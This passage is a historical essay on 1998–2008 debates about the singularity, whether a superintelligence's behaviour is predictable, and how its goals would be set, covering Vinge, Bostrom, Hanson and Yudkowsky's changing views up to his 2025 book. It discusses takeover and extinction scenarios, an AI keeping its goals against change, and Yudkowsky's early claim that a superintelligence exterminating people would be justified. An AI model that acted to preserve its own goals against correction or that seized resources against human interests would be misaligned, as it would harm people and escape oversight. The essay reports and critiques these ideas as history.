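Even an AI that did take over would face limits, and Nielsen argued that people can discover some of them without knowing what technology it would use. Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that faster-than-light signalling is impossible. In 1982, two groups of physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. People may therefore be able to find further limits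 by working out the consequences of existing theories.

Nielsen's example from computing was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A logic circuit is a network of simple components that each output a 0 or a 1. Given the whole circuit, a computer can quickly find its final output by working through the components in turn. In the succinct version, the computer receives only a short recipe for the circuit, and a recipe of a few pages can describe a circuit with 2^300 components, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nielsen wrote that there was a proof that neither an ordinary nor a quantum computer can solve this problem efficiently. Such a proof does exist for ordinary computers that follow fixed rules. For quantum computers, researchers in 1998 had good reason to believe the claim but no proof.

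Vinge accepted the general point. He recalled suggesting that, after the singularity, any goal humans could state and objectively measure would be attainable. But he thought Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that were unattainable.

Clemmensen could have accepted it too, since he had always made an exception for the laws of physics. The two men disagreed about the many futures that physics allows. A mind that cannot send signals faster than light can still cure every disease or kill everyone on Earth. Nielsen admitted that the limits he had described were "arguably not so interesting", and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. To predict which of the possible futures will happen, a forecaster also needs some idea of what superintelligences will do.

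### Three claims under one name

Bostrom thought that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things. In his comment, Bostrom (1998) named and defined them as follows:

- **Verticality:** a time when technology develops extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** a time beyond which "we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

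Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom pointed out that the first two could be true and the third false. Bostrom also thought that speed and superintelligence were partly separable. For example, he expected nanotechnology, the building of things molecule by molecule, to make progress very fast by the standards of 1998 even without superintelligence. Vinge replied that he saw Verticality only as a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

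Bostrom stressed that Unpredictability is a strong claim, because it means that nobody *can* know much about the world after the singularity, not just that nobody does. He doubted it, and predicted that a superintelligence would start to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the colonised region would be a sphere with a radius of fifty light years after a century. He also thought that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic theory would predict some of their behaviour. He further argued that one could predict much more from the values their makers gave them.

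Clemmensen had already objected to this type of forecast in July, when Hanson cited his own paper on space colonisation. Clemmensen praised the paper's reasoning, but said it assumed without support that superintelligences would want to expand and that there would be more than one. He said they might all decide to merge instead.

Bostrom's forecast depends partly on how many superintelligences there are. If there are many and they act independently, it doesn't matter much if most stay where they are, because the few that expand will fill the available space. If there is only one, the outcome depends on what it wants. More matter and energy would help it achieve many possible goals, but it might have a goal it could satisfy without leaving the solar system. The forecast is therefore quite plausible, but less secure than a physical limit such as the speed of light.

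The forecast also bears on the Fermi paradox, the question of why humans see no sign of other civilisations. If superintelligences usually spread through space, the lack of any sign of them suggests that few have arisen nearby. Bostrom rejected Vinge's explanation that advanced civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with. Replying to another commentator, the novelist David Brin, Vinge wrote that civilisations destroying themselves would explain the paradox better than the singularity does.

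### Vinge's replies

Vinge noticed that Hanson's commentators more often attacked his own claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. He answered with the weak unknowability claim, which he worded as "qualitatively less understandable" and still considered very credible.

His intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim, but he said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way, perhaps slowly. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a "more level-headed view of superhumanity", similar to Hanson's, increasingly plausible.

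Vinge described one such possibility, in which a superhuman, like a person, is conscious of only a small part of what its mind does. The part that made the final decisions might be no deeper than a human mind, though it would draw on an enormous amount of unconscious work. To us, the superhuman would seem much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Its decisions would be easier to imagine, though an outsider might still have no idea where its intuitions came from.

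He also attached a short piece from 1996, in which he had written that the posthuman world was in a sense "beyond human knowing" and then described it. He based the description on bacteria, which pass useful genes to one another, and on business corporations, which merge and split while much of their knowledge survives. Superhuman minds might likewise join to work on a large problem and separate afterwards, so that the losers of a competition would still take part in what followed. Like his 1993 forecasts, the piece is hard to reconcile with the strong unknowability claim.

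On 16 September he ranked the scenarios he would bet on, though he called doing so "really foolish". He ranked a very sudden takeoff, spread across many small connected computers, first, followed by no singularity at all because people never learn to manage complex software. These forecasts concern whether and how the singularity might arrive. He wrote that his concept did not specify or restrict the world after it. He still enjoyed speculating about that world, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so.

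### A singularity or a horizon?

The same day, list member Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity was only a prediction horizon, which would keep receding as people became more intelligent, so nobody would ever reach it. Another commentator, Alexander Chislenko, had already proposed "Concept Horizon" as a better name, because it implies an observer.

Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would think of the event as a horizon, but he preferred "singularity" for two reasons. First, he thought the change would probably be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, whereas ordinary human flexibility had been enough to cope with past technology. Second, "horizon" suggests that the traveller remains the same person. Vinge found it odd to say that an embryo moves past a horizon when it develops into a child. If future minds could merge and divide, it might be equally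 odd to say that "we" had moved on to better things.

Lorrey's horizon recedes because the observers' minds improve, so it is little help to people who have to make plans before their own minds have been enhanced. If the first superintelligence is a machine, they may still have ordinary human brains when it arrives. They could learn more in the meantime, as Hanson had said in July, but that would help them less than better minds would.

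### Hanson's concession and his complaint

On 7 September, Hanson conceded that it was "hard to object much" to Vinge's new description and that future technology might produce styles of thinking radically different from ours. He now saw timing as the main question. Most thoughtful people would agree that the world might become very hard to imagine in a billion years, he wrote, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI, which Vinge thought was only decades away.

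Hanson could not keep the debate on Vinge's version of the singularity. Yudkowsky told him that Vinge's claim was correct but too abstract to debate without a specific model. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky said he was asking about "Earth's Singularity" rather than Vinge's, while Hanson complained that the singularity "becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky seems to have seen the problem too, as on 18 September he posted a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which each man saw the singularity "as if he himself had invented it".

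Two days earlier, Hanson had read Vinge's restatement and given up, writing "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to hold people's attention, but Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast these changes would come, but did not treat them as part of the concept and was unwilling to defend them.

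This complaint is a little hard on Vinge, who had given some reasons for expecting rapid change, but it is fair on knowability. "Qualitatively less understandable" does not say which things will be harder to understand, or how much harder, so it is difficult to think of evidence that would count against it. *Models of Technological Singularity*, a later survey by Sandberg (reprinted 2013), noted that historical growth data probably cannot confirm or refute the idea of a prediction horizon. The strong unknowability claim is much more definite, because a single useful forecast would refute it, but nobody in 1998 could check a forecast about the world after superintelligence.

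## Did it make sense to plan for the time after superintelligence, and why did Yudkowsky change his answer?

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom pointed out that if people can foresee nothing about the world after superintelligence, as the strong unknowability claim holds, they cannot tell whether anything they do today will make that world better or worse. They would then have no reason to try to make the singularity happen in a desirable way. Bostrom thought they did have a reason, because they could influence what a superintelligence would value.

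### Bostrom's argument from values

Bostrom argued that humans will either build the first superintelligences or become them, so humans should be able to influence the superintelligences' values. The superintelligences could then use advanced technology to make the world fit those values. To predict the result, a forecaster would mainly need to know what the makers will value.

He called a version of this idea the "track hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, only a few values are likely to be widespread among the most influential people when the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines a track, which ends in the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Once events are on a track, they stay on it, and matter throughout colonised space gradually takes the form that the value requires.

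Bostrom did not expect a superintelligence to abandon its values for nobler ones. He thought that a tendency to revolt and pursue some "worthy" goal was at most a law of human psychology, which an artificial mind need not share. A superintelligence might have the sole purpose of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible. He wrote that the only implausible thing about this was that somebody would choose to build such a superintelligence.

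A forecaster who knew the track might still not know much about life on it. If a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure, people might not be able to work out which physical structures would contain the most pleasure, or imagine how it would feel. Bostrom accepted that posthumans might be incomprehensible in this sense. But someone who only has to choose between a world full of pleasure and a world full of park benches does not need those details.

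His argument is weakest on accidents. He allowed that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody intended, but only if someone made "a serious mistake". Such a mistake might be easy to make if the makers cannot state exactly what they value, or cannot check that their program values it too. In that case, people who never wanted park benches could still build a superintelligence that makes them.

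### Hanson's request and Vinge's answer

Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many smart people, and that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to think past it. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Sandberg worried that people who saw the singularity as all-powerful and inevitable would feel helpless.

Vinge replied that if the transition was slow (a "soft take-off"), it was "a matter of life and death" to think about what superhumans might be like. He expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he said would be "ever so much safer".

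A slow transition would give people time to use what they had worked out. But a fast one makes preparation more important, since nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. Vinge's example of a very fast take-off supports this. He imagined two states with military superintelligence programmes, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. They spy on each other, the race speeds up, and in its final hours both sides take huge risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". Anyone who finds the scenario believable has a reason to prevent the race.

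Vinge preferred to plan by comparing scenarios and looking for symptoms of each. If large software projects kept collapsing, for example, progress might be about to level off. If engineers began to describe their most powerful systems the way they would describe animals, or if machines caused lasting unemployment, the singularity was probably on its way. These symptoms would help people judge whether the singularity was coming, but not what it would be like.

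### Yudkowsky's case against choosing the goals

Yudkowsky wanted to act too, but he thought it was a mistake to give an AI human values. In his comment for Hanson's discussion, he warned readers that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He called the singularity good because minds smarter than ours would be better at working out what is truly good, more likely to be influenced by it and better able to bring it about. He wrote that if they exterminated someone, their reasons would be so compelling that the victim, given the same intelligence, would "helpfully commit suicide".

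He therefore proposed *interim goals*: the AI would start with no fixed goal and act so as to discover what is truly worth pursuing. The reasoning can be put as a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that something is truly worth pursuing, and *V*(*a*) how well an action *a* would serve it. If nothing is worth pursuing, every action has a value of zero. The expected value of *a* is then:

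*p* × *V*(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *V*(*a*)

As long as *p* is above zero, it does not affect which action is best, because it is the same for every action. The AI should therefore act as if something is worth pursuing. It does not yet know what that is, so it should first become intelligent enough to find out. Yudkowsky gave a "moderate probability" to all goals having zero value, but did not worry about it because it "cancels out".

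He also argued that this design was safer. The meaning of an imposed goal might shift. For example, an AI told to serve humans might come to count robots as human, and it would then keep acting on the altered goal. If an AI with interim goals started to reason badly, he expected it to lose its reasons for acting and do nothing.

Yudkowsky also argued that imposed goals would not last. An AI that keeps redesigning itself has many chances to lose a goal that nothing else in its thinking supports, and it could not work that goal out again as it could one that follows from good reasoning. He thought it 85% likely that, for any AI humans could design, there is a level of intelligence at which rational goals are certain to prevail over imposed ones. He accused people of "wishful thinking" if they expected to enjoy chocolate after the singularity.

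But the AI itself would choose the new designs. If its goal is to build park benches, it has a reason to make sure its next version has the same goal, since a version with other goals would build fewer. This supports Bostrom's view that a superintelligence would keep its fundamental values, although the AI could still lose them through an error.

The calculation also has a gap, because it gives every action a value of zero if there is no moral truth, even though people would still care whether they lived or died. Yudkowsky saw this and wrote that if morality was arbitrary and came from evolution, he "could be suicidally wrong", though he thought immortality and godhood might still be worth the risk.

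On the Extropians list, Yudkowsky argued that if something was objectively the moral thing to do, people could rely on superintelligences to be bound by the same reasoning. Bostrom was "not at all certain" that a superintelligence would be moral, since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. He was more willing to agree that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise what is good. But a mind can recognise that something is good without wanting to do it. Yudkowsky's plan therefore required that a moral truth exist, that a superintelligence could find it, and that finding it would change what the superintelligence did.

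Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment and distrusted it for that reason. He noted that many successful ideologies have called something both good and inevitable, whether or not it was, though he added that such claims are sometimes true.

### What the three questions imply

Yudkowsky could not answer his three questions about a superintelligence, but he worked out what would follow from different answers. The third question, whether the superintelligence would upgrade people by force, matters only if it values people.

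| Needs our atoms? | Values humans? | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | They die. |
| Yes | Yes | They become superintelligences or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient. Perhaps only the "valuable" part of them remains. |
| No | Yes | They become superintelligences if it is willing to use force. If not, they live in a simulated world until they are ready to change. |
| No | No | They probably get all the computing capacity they want, or keep their atoms and live undisturbed. |

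Everyone dies in only one of the four cases, when a superintelligence needs the atoms and doesn't value humans. If *a* is the probability that it needs the atoms, *v* is the probability that it values humans, and the two are independent, the probability of extinction is *a*(1 − *v*). Almost any large project can use more matter, so *a* may well be close to 1, in which case the risk is about 1 − *v* and planners should care most about whether they can raise *v*.

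Bostrom thought the makers could do this through their choice of values. Yudkowsky thought moral truth would settle the matter, whatever the makers wanted. He wrote that he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and that the arguments changed every month. He had once predicted that the Powers would be ethical, but by 1998 he recognised that the ultimate good "could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms".

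Some list members made plans for themselves instead. In March 1999, a member posting as den Otter proposed a spacecraft that could carry people to safety, perhaps on Mars, and support them for about ten years. Yudkowsky replied that the chance of some humans transcending while others died was "effectively zero", because nobody whose self survived the change would kill their fellow humans. This is a surprising argument from someone who expected human goals not to survive growing intelligence. A better objection is that a superintelligence could reach Mars in under an hour if it travelled at half the speed of light, like the colonisation wave in the earlier example.

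### A plan that stopped at superintelligence

In September 1999, in *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he wanted to serve the ultimate good, and that he hoped this would turn out to include "endless growth for every human being". Nothing in his AI design made this outcome more likely than any other.

Yudkowsky (1999) called *The Plan to Singularity* an "interventionist timeline" because he meant to change the future and not just predict it. He wanted to complete a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005. He chose these dates, which he did not think were the most likely, because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology might destroy humanity first.

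Under the plan, volunteers would write the core of an AI as open-source software, which anyone may read and improve. Companies would use it to make programming cheaper, and the resulting industry would pay for further progress. A non-profit institute, with one or two full-time developers at first, would fund the prototype and eventually run the "Last Program" on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky also discussed which groups to win over, how to evade regulation, and a possible move to Australia or China if American laws became too inconvenient.

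The plan ended when the AI could "decide what to do next", but it depended on a forecast of what would happen after that. Yudkowsky defined success as the existence of at least one transhuman, a mind beyond the human level, with enough power to prevent catastrophe. He was relying on this mind to want to prevent one. If he had known nothing about what it would do, he could not have said that building it was better than letting nanotechnology come first.

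### Who puts the goals there?

By September 2000, Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the new Singularity Institute and had changed his answer. In 1998 he had thought that an AI would gradually lose any end its makers chose as it became more intelligent. Now, in an Extropians thread about why an AI would want to be friendly, he distinguished "supergoals", the ends an AI pursues, from "subgoals", the steps it takes towards them. Past a certain level of intelligence, he wrote, "you can tell the AI what to do, but not how to do it".

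Somebody in the same thread had suggested that an AI would come to value diversity. Yudkowsky asked how such a goal would get into "an arbitrary piece of source code". His explanation for how friendliness to humans would get there was "Because the programming team put it there." The same question is a problem for his earlier view, because a wish to follow the moral truth also has to get into the code somehow. That is a good reason to give up the earlier view, though it may not be why he changed his mind.

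Mitchell Porter, another list member, described the new problem in February 2001. In *Six theses on superintelligence*, he separated the general theory of how a mind improves itself, which he considered a matter for computer science, from "the problem of the initial conditions", which he called ethical and political. He suspected that there was one best general strategy for becoming more intelligent. If so, successful AIs might improve in much the same way, and the differences that mattered to people would come from the goals each one started with.

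A few months later, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treated the AI's benevolence as something its designers had to produce. He asked whether an AI would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and described the design features a benevolent one would need. This was the beginning of *Friendly AI*, his term for an AI designed so that its actions and goals are good for humans and remain good as it improves itself.

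He also began to discuss life after the singularity, something he had called futile in 1996. *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) opens with questions such as whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would ever run out of fun.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim for. Roughly, the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act on the wishes that agree. Like interim goals, this leaves the details to a mind more capable than its makers. But the AI now starts from what humans want, whereas the earlier design had it look for a truth that might have nothing to do with humans. The makers can plan the starting point without being able to predict the outcome.

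Yudkowsky still had hopes about the outcome. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he imagined a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and finally disappears when nobody needs it. But he said he was barred from programming this picture into a Friendly AI, because it was only the thought of a human mind.

### Planning and prediction on SL4

In May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticised the Singularity Institute's approach on SL4. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought much of the disagreement was about how quickly AI would develop. Hibbard quoted him as saying that some members believed a radical insight could make one particular AI improve itself very rapidly, while others expected true AI to arrive gradually. Governments have time to act if AI develops gradually, but the first team's design may decide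 everything if one AI improves very rapidly.

Hibbard drafted an enforceable regulation for safe AI at the institute's request. In *SIAI critique*, his summary of the dispute, he accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process. He also linked to a defence of the institute's guidelines, according to which the guidelines were about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard answered that "values can only be derived from values". This is a strong objection to an AI that starts with no values, but a weaker one to an AI that refines the values its programmers gave it.

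The 2004 proposal also puzzled some members. On 12 June, Michael Roy Ames suggested that "collective volition", as Yudkowsky then called it, was just data that the AI would use to find out what humans want, before working out separately how to get there "without 'breaking any eggs'". Yudkowsky admitted that his wording was confusing but rejected this reading. He described the AI as a process that defined itself as an approximation to collective volition. He added that humans do not act by maximising expected utility, which involves multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, so an AI could not simply look up a complete list of human goals.

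Goertzel (2005) doubted that the proposal would ever matter. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, he called such ideas "highly science-fictional" and suspected that by the time anyone could build the necessary machine, humanity would already have handed over power to its artificial descendants or realised that it had never had such power. Whether the proposal matters also depends on how fast AI improves. If AI improves gradually in many places, nobody may be in a position to decide what goals all of it should have.

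On 3 May 2006, Bob Seidensticker asked Yudkowsky what anyone should do about irresponsible predictions that the public believes, and what he thought of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Yudkowsky thought popular futurism could not be fixed, and said it would be easier to build an AI than to stop people predicting when one would arrive. He called Kurzweil serious and honest, but thought his book *The Singularity Is Near* contained "far, far too many details to be true".

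His argument relied on the rule that two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is alone. If a forecast has ten independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them are right is about 35%. People often judge a more detailed story to be more likely, because the details make it more vivid. In one experiment, business students would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on a flight home from Thailand, but only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip.

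Yudkowsky applied this to planning as well as prediction. A defence against nanotechnological attack from any source is more useful than one against an attack by a particular country, and anything that makes humanity generally harder to wipe out is better still. He conceded that he had not disproved any specific detail in Kurzweil's book, and that somebody could make the same complaint about a physics textbook. But the rule shows how people can know something about a future they cannot describe, because "someone will create AI" is more likely than any story about how they will do it.

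By this standard, *The Plan to Singularity* had been much too specific. By April 2001, Yudkowsky had added a note saying that much of it was obsolete, including the open-source development. In his reply to Seidensticker, he said that he had learned of research on such biases only in 2003, and had then thrown out all his earlier futurism and started again. He later called everything he had written in 2002 or before "completely obsolete", which includes *Creating Friendly AI* as well as the essays of the 1990s.

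Yudkowsky had already named a more basic error on SL4 on 29 December 2004. Replying to Justin Corwin about what investors want to know about AI, he warned that people who keep arguing against one question come to focus on it even when it is the wrong one. As an example, he said he had been "so mistaken earlier in my life about the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences).

### Predicting the win but not the moves

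In "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007), Yudkowsky separated three ideas that people called "the singularity". *FAI FAQ draft*, a later explanation that follows his division, lists them as accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The event horizon is the idea that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman minds. Separating the ideas let Yudkowsky argue for an intelligence explosion without claiming that nobody could know what would follow.

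In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he explained how such knowledge was possible. Someone watching the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov play a much weaker opponent cannot predict his moves, but can predict that he will win. A passenger in a strange city may not know where the driver will turn, but still expects to arrive at the airport. Chess ratings can be used to quantify such predictions. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points, and calculating this requires no information about individual moves.

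Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the argument again in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, the stronger player is the chess program Stockfish 17. They argue that as an AI gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goals.

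However, the observer has to know where that is. Kasparov's opponents know that he wants to checkmate them, and passengers have told the driver where to go. If Kasparov secretly wanted to lose in exactly forty moves, his skill would make the prediction that he will win less accurate. When nobody knows what an AI wants, the argument supports only forecasts that hold for nearly any goal, for example that the AI will gather matter and energy. Such forecasts help answer the first of Yudkowsky's 1998 questions, whether a superintelligence would need our atoms, but not the second, whether it would value us. To predict extinction, he and Soares also need to show that an AI is unlikely to end up valuing humans, which the chess analogy does not show.
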